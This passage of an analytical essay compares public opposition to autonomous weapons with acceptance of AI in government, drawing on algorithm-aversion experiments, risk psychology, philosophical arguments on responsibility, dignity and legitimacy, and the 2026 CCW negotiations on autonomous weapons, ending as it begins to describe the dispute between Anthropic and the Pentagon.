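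*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which made the term famous, found specifically that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. Logg and colleagues point out that other researchers have cited this paper as if it showed how often people use algorithms. According to *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, some researchers use the term only when people reject a recognisably better algorithm, while others include any basic disapproval of algorithms.

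The effect found in 2015 might still widen the gap between how people react to AI in weapons and AI in government. Everyone can see the error when a drone hits a school, but when software slightly misjudges thousands of benefit claims, most people never see a mistake that could reduce their confidence in it.

### A little control over the result

People become much more willing to use an algorithm if they can change its output, even slightly. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) paid participants for accurate forecasts of outcomes such as students' performance in a mathematics test. Participants chose between their own judgement and an imperfect algorithm. About a third chose the algorithm when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with about three quarters when they could adjust them. Participants still preferred the adjustable algorithm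 when the researchers severely restricted the adjustments.

A German experiment, *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion*, replicated this result. Letting participants change the algorithm's results by a few per cent reduced their aversion, but letting them influence its design did so only to a limited extent. This may be because people want to feel in charge when the decision is made. If they mainly wanted accurate forecasts, they would have more reason to value influence over the design, which affects every forecast. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) similarly suggests that being able to adjust a prediction gives people a sense of control and perhaps of ownership over the decision.

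Bigman and Gray found that most participants also wanted a human to have the final say in a life-and-death case. Of 100 participants, 4 wanted HealthComp to decide on the child's surgery, 32 wanted the doctor to decide alone, and 64 wanted the doctor to decide after hearing HealthComp's recommendation.

The ability to correct a decision could explain why people object more to autonomous weapons than to AI government. Nobody can adjust a missile strike after it has killed someone, and polls often describe autonomous weapons as working "without human intervention". People can imagine overruling an AI that runs a ministry, or voting to remove it. The experiments don't prove that respondents had this in mind, and forecasting test scores for a small payment is far from living under an AI government. But the results suggest that people may accept a powerful system if they have even a little control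 over it.

### Dread and imagination

In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic described studies in which people rated dozens of hazards, from bicycles to nuclear power. Their ratings reflected two main dimensions. Hazards scored high on "dread" if they seemed uncontrollable, fatal and potentially catastrophic, and high on "unknown" if they were new, hard to observe and slow to cause harm. The more dread a hazard aroused, the riskier people thought it was and the more strictly they wanted government to regulate it, while the unknown dimension mattered much less.

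An autonomous weapon is deadly and gives its target no control, so it should score high on dread. Slow dependence on AI is new and hard to observe, and its harm is delayed, so it would score high on the dimension that worries people less. But a weapon that kills one person at a time is not catastrophic in Slovic's sense, and some people may dread it mainly because they imagine thousands of such weapons.

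People also tend to think a danger is more likely when they can easily picture it. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman used the term "availability heuristic" for judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In an experiment they published in 1973, participants heard lists of men's and women's names in which one sex had slightly fewer names, but those names were more famous. Most participants wrongly thought that sex had more names on the list, because its names were easier to remember.

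Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues tested imagination more directly in 1985 by asking students to imagine catching a disease. Its symptoms were either familiar, such as headaches and muscle aches, or hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. Students who tried to imagine the hard-to-picture symptoms thought they were less likely to catch the disease. Slow dependence on AI is also hard to picture, so even someone who tries to imagine it may conclude that the danger is small.

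The closest test with AI is the British experiment by Wuttke and colleagues, in which the warning about dependency greatly increased participants' feeling of lost control. This fits the idea that slow dependence seems harmless mainly because people can't picture it. But participants may also have learned new facts from the warning, so the experiment can't show whether the increase came from those facts or from a clearer picture. A better test would give all participants the same facts but present them to half as a story about one office.

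### Victims and culprits

People may care more about one named victim than about many anonymous ones, but this effect is at best less reliable than its fame suggests. In 2007 Small, Loewenstein and Slovic gave participants five dollars and invited them to donate some of it to fight hunger in Africa. Those who read about a girl called Rokia gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about millions of people gave $1.14. Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated the experiment in 2023 with a much larger sample and found no such effect.

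It also explains the polls on weapons poorly, since they mention targets but no victim for respondents to pity. Bigman and Gray's drone experiment tested something similar with AI. Killing four children instead of the terrorist lowered the average permissibility rating from 3.08 to 2.37, but did not significantly change the gap between ratings of human and machine decisions. Sympathy for the victims made people more critical of the strike whether a human or a machine had ordered it.

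People also tend to judge a harmful act more harshly than a failure to prevent the same harm. In a 1991 study by Spranca, Minsk and Baron, participants read about a tennis player who knew his opponent was allergic to an ingredient in a salad dressing. They often thought it worse if he recommended the dressing than if he kept quiet while his opponent ordered it, although he wanted the same result in both cases. Jamison, Yay and Feldman replicated this effect in 2020.

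Firing a weapon is an obvious act, whereas an office comes to depend on AI largely through omissions, as when managers stop training new staff and nobody checks the software's recommendations. If people judge these cases as they judged the tennis player, slow dependence should seem less blameworthy. Apparently nobody has tested this with AI. This explanation also can't account for the support in Rasmussen's poll, since the proposal there was to transfer power openly.

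### Matchmaking, religious advice and AI takeover

Any explanation of the contrast should also account for cases that don't fit it. Americans are even less willing to let AI play a role in matchmaking or religious advice than in governing, though neither involves killing. AI takeover also alarms people, even though it would affect everyone. The table shows what each mechanism predicts.

| Mechanism | Weapons worse than policy | Matchmaking and religious advice rejected | Takeover alarming |
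|---|---|---|---|
| Moral decisions need a mind | Only if policy seems less moral | Partly, as both seem to need feeling | Not clearly |
| AI is suited to enforcing rules | Only if policy seems to be rule enforcement | Partly, as neither has clear rules | No |
| AI is suited to objective tasks | Only if policy seems objective | Yes | No |
| People want to adjust the result | Yes | No, as people can ignore advice | Yes |
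| Dread | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ease of imagining | Yes | No | Yes |
| Identifiable victims | Weakly | No | No |
| Acts are worse than omissions | Only compared with slow dependence | No | Yes, if the AI seizes power |

No mechanism predicts all three results without further assumptions. Dread and imagination predict alarm about weapons and takeover, but dating advice inspires little dread. The preference for humans in subjective tasks predicts the rejection of AI matchmakers but doesn't apply to takeover. People probably have at least two kinds of objection to AI, one to danger they can't control and another to machines in parts of life that they consider human.

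Eriksson and colleagues' study of 100 uses gives some evidence for this. For each use, participants ticked which of five qualities it had, and the table shows the share who ticked each quality.

| Use of AI | Acceptability (1–7) | Risky | Beneficial | Dishonest | Unnatural | Reduces accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding to launch conventional weapons | 1.34 | 97% | 11% | 34% | 64% | 64% |
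| Drafting political policies | 2.62 | 69% | 29% | 40% | 44% | 65% |
| Being the only way to find a partner | 2.65 | 75% | 26% | 29% | 61% | 29% |
| Giving spiritual guidance | 3.03 | 33% | 27% | 12% | 73% | 20% |
| Managing electricity and water | 3.51 | 81% | 39% | 3% | 29% | 49% |

Together, the five qualities predicted 91% of the variation in how acceptable the 100 uses were, while risk and benefit alone predicted 70%. Spiritual guidance shows why the other qualities matter, since only a third of participants thought it risky but almost three quarters thought it unnatural. Most participants thought AI control of electricity and water was risky, but few found it unnatural or dishonest, and it was the most acceptable of the five uses.

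Participants were equally likely to say that the weapon and AI policy drafting reduce accountability, so accountability can't explain why they found the weapon worse. The researchers' regression for organisational uses implies that the weapon should score about one point lower than policy drafting, roughly half because it is riskier and half because it seems more unnatural. The actual difference was 1.28 points. People thus seem to object to the weapon both because it is dangerous and because it does something they think a machine shouldn't do.

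These figures probably exaggerate how well the five qualities explain people's judgements. Participants ticked the qualities and rated acceptability in the same survey, and "unnatural" may partly be another word for "wrong". To check this, the researchers averaged the answers of people who accepted a use with those of people who rejected it, giving both groups equal weight. The qualities then predicted 47% of the variation, which is still substantial. The researchers had also chosen these five qualities from a list of 12 because they were the best predictors in a pilot study.

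AI takeover is different because nobody is asking permission for it. It may alarm people because they think of AI as an agent with its own goals. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, described a fictional office assistant called Corion to 254 US adults. In one version, Corion could turn itself on and stop its calculations to read about the wind, while in the other it could do nothing until somebody switched it on. People who read about the autonomous Corion rated AI in general about half a point more harmful on a seven-point scale.

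However, they were not significantly more supportive of banning advanced AI. An assistant that reads about the wind is a mild example of autonomy, and a more threatening example might have increased support for bans. Still, the experiment suggests that people can become more worried about AI without wanting stricter rules. When the researchers described Corion as having feelings rather than autonomy, perceived harm and support for bans both rose, but sentience did not consistently affect either one across the four experiments.

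If takeover frightens people because it involves a rebellious agent, gradual disempowerment should frighten them less, even if it ended in the same loss of control, since it doesn't require any AI to want power. No experiment has compared the two. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 publications on public attitudes to AI and found that the empirical studies almost never covered artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do most of what people can. Researchers have mostly asked about AI used in hospitals, schools and offices, or about AI in general, so they know much more about why people distrust a particular machine than about how people would react to a society that depended on many of them.

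## Can a person consistently hold both views?

Rejecting killer robots while accepting AI in government is not in itself a contradiction, because the two judgements are about different things. The views can both be held consistently if the reason for rejecting the weapon depends on something special about killing. But if that reason applies equally to an AI that runs a ministry, anyone who holds both views needs to explain why they accept that AI.

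Much of the public holds consistent views. Someone who wants AI to help officials but not replace them, and to help soldiers but not fire for them, is applying one rule to both. Only the minority who would give AI actual power may be inconsistent. Even they could consistently let an AI control taxes and schools while humans keep the decision to kill. But it is hard to keep that decision with humans while letting AI command the world's largest militaries, because a commander decides where an army attacks even if soldiers pull the triggers.

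### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Death is permanent, while a benefits office that wrongly rejects an application can pay the arrears later. A government can also test software in one region and withdraw it if it performs badly. This difference fits the common view in the ITIF poll that AI is not yet reliable enough to make life-and-death military decisions without oversight.

But soldiers' mistakes are permanent too. Irreversibility makes accuracy matter more, but it is a reason to prefer soldiers only if they are more accurate than machines. Suppose that soldiers and machines each made 10,000 decisions to fire, and that soldiers killed the wrong person 200 times and machines 100 times. All of those deaths would be irreversible, so on this count the machines would be the better choice.

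Many Americans seem to reason this way. *Algorithmic Aversion?* reports an experiment in which 999 US citizens read about a UN-mandated operation against insurgents and chose between a remote-controlled drone and an autonomous one. Most disliked the autonomous drone at first, but support for it rose sharply when they read that it was even slightly less likely to hit the wrong target. People who respond like this can consistently accept AI in government while opposing autonomous weapons, but only until those weapons become more accurate.

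Some caution would be reasonable even then, because the same flaw can repeat in every copy of a weapon and test conditions differ from those on a battlefield. Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, suggests that a person might recognise that insurgents burying their dead, or children forced to carry rifles, are no threat, when a machine might not. AI has improved a great deal since 2018, so these examples may not hold for much longer. Still, discovering software's weaknesses through its mistakes does far more harm when people can't repair the damage.

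The argument is also weaker than it looks when applied to government, because reversing a policy doesn't always reverse its effects. If an AI in charge of a budget moved money from ambulances to roads, 50 more people might die in a year because help arrived late. Restoring the funding the next year would not bring them back. Nobody could tell which patients a faster ambulance would have saved, so no family would know that it had a complaint. A wrongly targeted missile might kill fewer people, but it would be clear who they were.

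A drone strike cannot be undone, whereas a late benefit payment can be put right, but much of what governments do is also irreversible. A person who objects to AI decisions to kill because they are irreversible should also object to AI control of health budgets, evictions and prison sentences, at least until the AI has proved reliable.

### Who answers for a death?

A different reason for keeping humans in charge of killing is that somebody must be responsible for it. The philosopher Robert Sparrow made this argument well before the present boom in AI. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft under AI control that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow considers who should stand trial here and rejects each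 candidate:

- **The programmers** may have warned the army about the system's limits, and they could not predict what a machine that learns from experience would do.
- **The commanding officer** sent the aircraft into battle but did not control its choice of target.
- **The machine** cannot suffer, so nothing done to it would count as punishment.

Sparrow illustrates the responsibility gap by comparing autonomous weapons with child soldiers, who act independently enough that their commanders don't fully control them but are too immature to take the blame. He argues that fighting justly requires someone who can answer for each death, because otherwise we treat our enemies "like vermin". Relatives are also entitled to know who killed a person and why.

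Sparrow's argument does not cover every autonomous weapon. He accepts that firing a simple "fire and forget" missile is like firing long-range artillery, where the officer takes responsibility for shells that miss their target. The responsibility gap appears only as a system begins to make choices its users could not foresee.

Critics deny that autonomous weapons create a responsibility gap. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017) argues that it is incoherent to say a weapon genuinely makes decisions but bears no responsibility for them. Child soldiers are a fair counterexample, since they plainly make decisions for which we hesitate to blame them. A more practical reply to worries about a gap is that the law already deals with people who use others to do wrong, and IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* points to existing doctrines that could cover autonomous weapons. A senior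 officer could also agree in advance to answer for whatever the machines do.

Sparrow thinks it is unfair to punish officers for acts they could not control. This seems less unfair if they volunteered for the responsibility and could have refused to use the weapon. But an officer who only signed for the responsibility still could not tell a family why the machine targeted their son, so it is easier to make someone legally punishable for the death than to explain it.

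Families would want the same explanation from an AI-run health service that refused a treatment. A minister who had neither made nor understood the decision would be in much the same position as Sparrow's officer. Decision support can also make it hard to hold anyone responsible. Sparrow describes fighter pilots who have only seconds to act and rely on a computer to tell friend from foe. He doubts that we could hold a pilot responsible if the computer was wrong. Anyone who rejects autonomous weapons on grounds of responsibility should also be uneasy about AI that draws up target lists, which respondents in the nine-country study by Jungherr and colleagues accepted quite readily.

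People could still be justified in tolerating AI more in administration, because a state can repay a wrongly withheld benefit without first deciding whose fault it was. A gap in responsibility therefore does less harm there than in decisions to kill. This applies only where repayment is an adequate remedy and people can get it.

### Dignity and the right to a human decision

Another argument is that a machine wrongs its victims by deciding to kill them, even if it chooses the right targets and somebody takes responsibility. Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, bases this on human rights and due process, the right to have one's case properly considered. The laws of war require an attacker to weigh civilian lives against a military objective, and Asaro argues that this means deliberating about the people who might die, not just classifying them correctly as civilians or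 combatants. Tests could show whether a machine classifies people as well as a soldier does, but whether it ought to have the authority to kill them is a moral question that tests can't settle.

Asaro and Sparrow helped found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which called for discussion of a ban in 2009, so both are advocates as well as philosophers. Their conclusion is still close to the view of most people, who agree that machines should never decide on life and death.

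Other philosophers doubt that "dignity" describes what is wrong with these weapons. In Sharkey's account of the debate, Dieter Birnbacher complains that people use the word for anything immoral, and Saxton points out that war in general sacrifices human beings to military aims. A civilian burned to death by a human pilot does not obviously die with more dignity than one shot by a machine. Sharkey concludes that autonomous weapons do offend against dignity, as do other weapons and technologies, and prefers to base the case for a ban mainly on what machines cannot do.

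If other technologies also offend against dignity, the dignity argument is a poor defence of tolerating AI government. Asaro notes that similar arguments might apply to automated decisions about arrest, deportation, eviction, health care and voting rights. He writes that when a state determines someone's human rights, "the ultimate agents and officials of the state must themselves be human." According to Sharkey, the late Christof Heyns, a UN investigator of unlawful killings, went further and wanted meaningful human control to guide the use of AI in general.

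The duty to consider people properly also applies when lives are not at stake. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue in *What we owe to decision-subjects* that decision-makers owe such consideration to the people they decide about, and that automated systems sometimes violate this duty. On that view, a loan applicant has a weaker version of the complaint that Asaro makes on behalf of a soldier.

The dignity argument leaves some room for AI in government. Asaro's principle concerns decisions about a particular person's rights, so it doesn't obviously exclude an AI that sets interest rates or plans a railway timetable. It does exclude one that determines people's basic rights, as in one of Rasmussen's proposals. A person could accept that proposal and still oppose AI decisions to kill by claiming that only killing requires a human decision. That position is consistent, but it rests on a narrower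 principle than Asaro's and needs its own argument.

### Better than the people it replaces

Supporters of AI in government can reply that these arguments hold machines to a higher standard than officials, and that waiting for perfect AI leaves people subject to officials' mistakes and prejudices. Danaher takes this reply seriously in *The Threat of Algocracy*, despite being worried about rule by algorithm. Tax authorities, for example, are often short of staff, and algorithms can search financial records continuously for signs of evasion. Tal Zarsky suggests that limiting officials' discretion could protect minorities from unconscious bias. Danaher doesn't fully endorse this, since programmers can build the same bias into the software, but thinks careful design could reduce it.

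Someone who supports AI government because politicians are flawed faces the difficulty that soldiers are flawed too. They panic, take revenge and fire at imagined threats. A person who compares AI ministers with real politicians, but AI weapons with an ideal soldier, is using two standards. Using real people as the standard in both cases supports AI government but not AI weapons only if politicians compare less favourably than soldiers with the machines that would replace them.

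Asaro's general answer to claims that machines would make fewer errors is that a machine better at telling civilians from combatants can advise the soldier, who still decides. The same arrangement would work in a ministry, and it would provide much of the benefit without transferring any authority. It would not satisfy people who think politicians know what they should do but don't do it, because a corrupt minister can ignore good advice. Publishing the advice would at least let voters see when that happens.

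### What a good appeal is worth

An example with invented figures shows how much the case for AI in administration depends on people being able to contest decisions. Out of 10,000 benefits decisions, human officials get 200 wrong and an AI gets 100 wrong. Some of the people affected appeal, and the office corrects some of the errors.

| Who decides | Errors at first | Share corrected on appeal | Errors that stand |
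|---|---|---|---|
| Human officials | 200 | 90% | 20 |
| AI, with equally good appeals | 100 | 90% | 10 |
| AI, with weaker appeals | 100 | 80% | 20 |
| AI, with poor appeals | 100 | 50% | 50 |

An AI that makes half as many mistakes as officials can still leave more people with a wrong decision if appeals correct fewer of its mistakes. If officials make 200 wrong decisions and appeals correct 90% of them, 20 remain. If the AI makes 100 wrong decisions, 10 remain when appeals correct 90% of them, but 50 remain when appeals correct only half. The AI leaves fewer people with a wrong decision than the officials do only if appeals correct more than 80% of its mistakes.

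That standard is hard to meet, because an error is corrected only if the person realises that something is wrong and appeals, and the appeal then succeeds. If 90% of those with a wrong decision appealed and 88% of their appeals succeeded, the office would correct 79% of the errors (0.90 × 0.88), and the AI would do slightly worse than the officials.

Danaher gives several reasons why people may find an algorithm's decision hard to challenge. Companies and governments often keep their algorithms secret, sometimes to stop people from gaming them. Systems that learn their own rules from data often can't produce an explanation that a person would understand. New software also runs on top of older software by other teams, so even an expert would need a long time to work out what caused a result. An appeal will also achieve little if the official who hears it simply trusts the machine.

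An AI that made fewer than 20 mistakes in 10,000 decisions would do better than the officials in this example even if the office corrected none of its errors. The figures treat all errors as equal, although refusing a family its only income is worse than paying it slightly too much. They also count only departures from the rules, so an AI that applied a cruel rule perfectly would make no errors, and there would be nothing to correct on appeal. The remedy for a bad rule is political, so it matters whether people could still change it.

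### Rule by algorithm

Danaher uses "algocracy" for government in which algorithms structure and limit what people can do within the system. The term covers both advisory and automated systems and doesn't imply that a computer has seized power. The question is whether such a government would be legitimate, meaning that it has the right to impose its decisions on people.

Danaher argues that legitimacy depends on both good results and a proper procedure. A court that tortured witnesses would be illegitimate even if its verdicts were accurate. A proper procedure must let people take part in decisions and understand them. Growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder, so it threatens legitimacy even when the results are good. If an algorithm picks out likely tax evaders, for example, citizens must be able to examine and criticise the factors it uses, not just be told that it is used.

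Danaher illustrates the danger with Amazon's warehouses, where an algorithm puts each product wherever there is space, so that unrelated goods sit side by side. This saves space and time, but workers can no longer find anything without the software. If a legal system developed in the same way, even the people who ran it would be unable to understand it. This could happen without anyone intending it, even if each change were a sensible improvement.

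The standard may be too strict, since few citizens understand the current tax code and officials can't always explain their own judgements. In *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, Volkov (2025) accepts that opacity can make a government illegitimate, but only because opaque rulers go on to violate duties they owe the public. Volkov argues that algorithms don't seem to have duties in the same sense, so critics need a different explanation of what would be wrong with rule by algorithm.

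The republican tradition in political philosophy (which has nothing to do with the US party) holds that freedom requires more than good treatment, because people also need some power over those who have power over them. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) gives the example of a slave whose kindly master never interferes. The slave can do as he likes but is not free, because the master could step in at any moment. The political theorist Philip Pettit defines domination as the capacity to interfere in another person's choices "with impunity and at will".

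An AI that governed well but that nobody could overrule would look much like the kindly master. Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, whose work Hamilton discusses, argue that algorithms might reduce domination, because an algorithm has no will of its own to impose and leaves less to an official's mood or pride. But they add that if a bank uses an algorithm to decide on loans, its customers must be able to challenge the decisions, or the algorithm may just carry out the will of the people who made it. Hamilton agrees, so the three disagree mostly about how often real systems will allow such challenges.

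A person who values non-domination can therefore object to autonomous weapons and to some forms of AI government for the same reason. People who live beneath armed drones are at the mercy of whoever sent them, even if the drones never fire. This is also true of remote-controlled drones, so the argument is not about autonomy alone. The same person can accept AI doing much of a government's work as long as citizens can inspect, overrule and replace it. Rasmussen's first proposal, which would take power away from most human lawmakers, would weaken the people through whom citizens inspect, overrule and replace AI.

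### Which of these reasons do people give?

Someone can consistently forbid machines to kill and accept AI with real power in government if humans keep the decisions that take away particular people's lives or basic rights, people can discover and correct most of the AI's other mistakes, and voters can take the power back. The reasons people give pollsters only partly match these conditions.

Most opponents of autonomous weapons in the 2020–21 Ipsos poll said that letting machines kill crosses a moral line. That objection is about killing, so people who hold it can consistently accept AI control of other matters, although it doesn't explain why killing is different. Opponents who feared technical failures could consistently accept AI where failures are easy to repair. Those who worried that nobody would be accountable have a reason to oppose AI control of ministries too.

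However, accountability may matter less to people than they say. In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, telling participants that military officers would be responsible for civilian deaths did not measurably increase support for the autonomous drone. Participants may not have believed this, or, like Sparrow, they may have thought that naming an officer would not solve the problem. The researchers also found only limited evidence that concern for human dignity increased opposition. The risk of hitting the wrong target had the clearest effect, and people should be willing to apply that concern about error to any AI system, armed or not.

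Much less is known about why people support AI government. If they mainly want to be rid of bad politicians, they still have no assurance that they could get rid of a bad AI. In the British experiment by Wuttke and colleagues, the warning about contestability lowered participants' trust, which suggests that people do care about control once someone raises it.

Many people in the OECD's survey also doubted that their government would keep humans in charge of critical decisions. Anyone who shares that doubt has good reason to reject both AI control of government and autonomous weapons. The hardest position to defend is that an AI may determine people's rights but a human must approve every shot, because those rights include the right to life.

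## Which AI risks get regulated, and does public alarm decide it?

Governments have not regulated AI risks in order of how much they alarm people. People react more strongly to a drone that picks its own victims than to an office that slowly comes to depend on software. Yet no treaty specifically restricts autonomous weapons, while California forbids health insurers to let AI refuse a treatment as medically unnecessary. The common claim that governments regulate vivid, bounded risks and not diffuse ones is partly right, but it describes what they discuss better than the rules they adopt.

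### How alarm could turn into law

Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999) describes one way public alarm can lead to law. People tend to judge a danger as more likely when they can easily picture it (the availability heuristic), and talking about the danger makes it easier to picture. Some people join in because they take other people's worry as evidence, while others hide their doubts to avoid looking callous. Activists and politicians can deliberately encourage this process, and legislators then face demands for action that may have little to do with the size of the risk. One of the paper's examples is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built around a chemical dump. The outcry over it helped persuade Congress in 1980 to pay for cleaning up toxic sites.

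*After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland's study of sudden disasters, defines a "focusing event" as one that is rare and harmful, hits a particular place or group, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at about the same time. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 is a standard case, because Congress passed an oil pollution law the next year after a long deadlock. A drone hitting a school would fit the definition well. A tax office's gradual loss of expertise may also be harmful, but it meets almost none of the other criteria.

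In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), James Q. Wilson asked who bears the costs of a rule and who benefits from it. If the costs fall on a few companies and the benefits are spread thinly over everyone, the companies have far more reason to fight the rule than any citizen has to support it. The rule will usually pass only if a campaigner, journalist or politician rouses the public, so public alarm matters most where the opponents are organised.

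Charli Carpenter, whose poll on autonomous weapons Horowitz disputed, studied an earlier stage, when campaign groups choose their causes, in *"Lost" Causes* (2014). Human rights and disarmament groups can run only a few campaigns at a time, and a new cause gets little attention until a well-connected organisation adopts it. Those organisations consider how a cause fits their mandate and their partners' work, as well as how much harm is at stake. Opponents of autonomous weapons found such sponsors before the weapons had killed many people, whereas opponents of infant male circumcision, another of Carpenter's cases, failed to find them.

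The first three theories came mainly from American domestic politics, where a legislature can impose a rule on companies that oppose it. A treaty binds only the states that agree to it, so even strong public alarm around the world may not produce one.

### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

Campaigners put autonomous weapons on the international agenda before most people had thought about them. Human Rights Watch published its first report on them in November 2012, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in April 2013. In November 2013, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to discuss autonomous weapons. No disaster preceded these events, so they fit Carpenter's account better than Birkland's. The large international polls came later, so the opposition they recorded did not start the talks.

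The CCW has 128 member states and bans or restricts weapons that are especially cruel or indiscriminate. It works by consensus, which in practice lets any member block a decision. Informal meetings began in 2014 and a formal group of government experts first met in 2017. In 2019 the members adopted 11 non-binding principles. From 2023 the experts' task was to formulate elements of an "instrument" without deciding what kind it would be.

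The talks on autonomous weapons were supposed to finish in September 2026. Most countries at the meeting supported the draft, but diplomats said the United States and Russia proposed late changes and deletions (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*). The American position had hardened over the previous six months, and the United States formally approached at least six countries to win their support. It wanted something closer to guidelines than a treaty, arguing that the law of war already governs these weapons. Russia, India and Turkey took a similar view. The experts eventually adopted a weakened report.

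The legal argument has some force, because the law of war forbids attacks that fail to distinguish civilians from fighters, whatever weapon the attacker uses. But it does not expressly require a human to choose each target, which most people tell pollsters they want. Enforcing existing law more strictly would make autonomous weapons safer for civilians without necessarily putting a person in charge of them.

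Most governments want to go further. On 29 October, 163 countries voted in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee for the CCW to begin negotiating an instrument, 5 voted against and 9 abstained. The opponents were the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). In December 2024, only Russia, Belarus and North Korea had voted against a General Assembly resolution on the same weapons. The October resolution had the support of 92% of the 177 countries that took part, which would have been ample under majority rule. But it only recommended negotiations to the CCW, where any of the opponents that belongs to the convention could block them.

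Before the CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, a group of seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, asked for 25 days of negotiations and a draft treaty in 2027. Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028, ending with a draft "protocol", the CCW's term for a treaty on a particular kind of weapon. Early in the week, a clear majority of states backed a 2028 deadline, and a dozen wanted to finish within a year.

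The proposal then shrank almost word by word. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the drafts through the last two days:

| When | What the draft proposed |
|---|---|
| Start of the week | "Negotiate" a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | Alternatives in brackets: "consider and formulate" for "negotiate", "instrument or instruments" for "protocol" |
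| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Russia's chief delegate reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept "negotiations" of any kind. Løvold's account favours a treaty, and its publisher, Lex International, sponsored the most recent Ipsos poll on these weapons, but the outcome is not in dispute. The experts have 2027 and 2028 to draft the instrument and will then recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, according to the legal news service Jurist. The decision will again require consensus.

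Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called this a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that the conference had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Thöni is partly right, since experts who previously had to list elements of an instrument must now write one. But this is a small step for 13 years of talks, because the experts gained that task only after the majority had given up any assurance about what the text will forbid or whom it will bind.

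Autonomous weapons are the clearest case against the idea that public alarm decides what gets regulated. Public opposition has been broad and fairly steady, most governments share it, and a permanent campaign keeps reminding them of it. Public opinion doesn't explain the American vote either, because about three quarters of Americans still favoured a treaty after hearing the arguments on both sides. Their government could ignore them at little political risk, since few voters choose a candidate over AI. India is different, as it was one of the few countries where the 2020–21 Ipsos poll found majority support for the weapons.

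Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate one outside the CCW, as other governments did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. Those treaties grew out of campaigns against weapons whose victims were very visible, but the United States, Russia and China have joined neither. An autonomous weapons treaty without these three countries would still stigmatise the weapons and might discourage some companies from building them, but it wouldn't bind the armies most able to use them.

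### Human control of nuclear weapons, and what was written down

The United States and China have made a narrower commitment. At their November 2024 meeting in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control, and both governments recorded this in their written accounts. However, it is a political statement that doesn't define control or give either side a way to check on the other.

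It also required neither government to give anything up, because neither wanted a machine to be able to start a nuclear war. Autonomous drones do offer a military advantage, because they can keep working when the enemy jams their radio links. Public dread of both weapons is high, and the main difference seems to be how much the armed forces expect to gain from autonomy.

Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026 also led the two governments to announce a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents, according to official texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Neither measure restricts any use of AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House calls the first the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred name for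 AI, and said it would meet by November.

The stronger promise exists mainly in an interview. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", as quoted (with "SI" for AI) in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement released after the talks included this agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). China's account said more generally that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

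Bessent's first formulation covers any military decision, but his second covers only "major" ones, which probably excludes a drone destroying one truck. "Involved" is also vague, since a general who approves an operation in the morning is involved in every shot that machines fire that afternoon. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

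Such language can commit a government to little. Bessent gave the interview on 20 November. By 3:30 the next morning in Geneva, the conference had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate", a change that Løvold says both Russia and the United States had sought. An American official thus endorsed human involvement in principle in the same week that American diplomats resisted a mandate to write it into law. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could put the promise in writing.

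### Anthropic's two limits

The United States also had a public argument in 2026 about whether a company may set limits that the government has not. Anthropic, one of several firms supplying AI models to the Pentagon, refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company to drop the restrictions by 27 February or lose its contract, and military officials threatened further measures.

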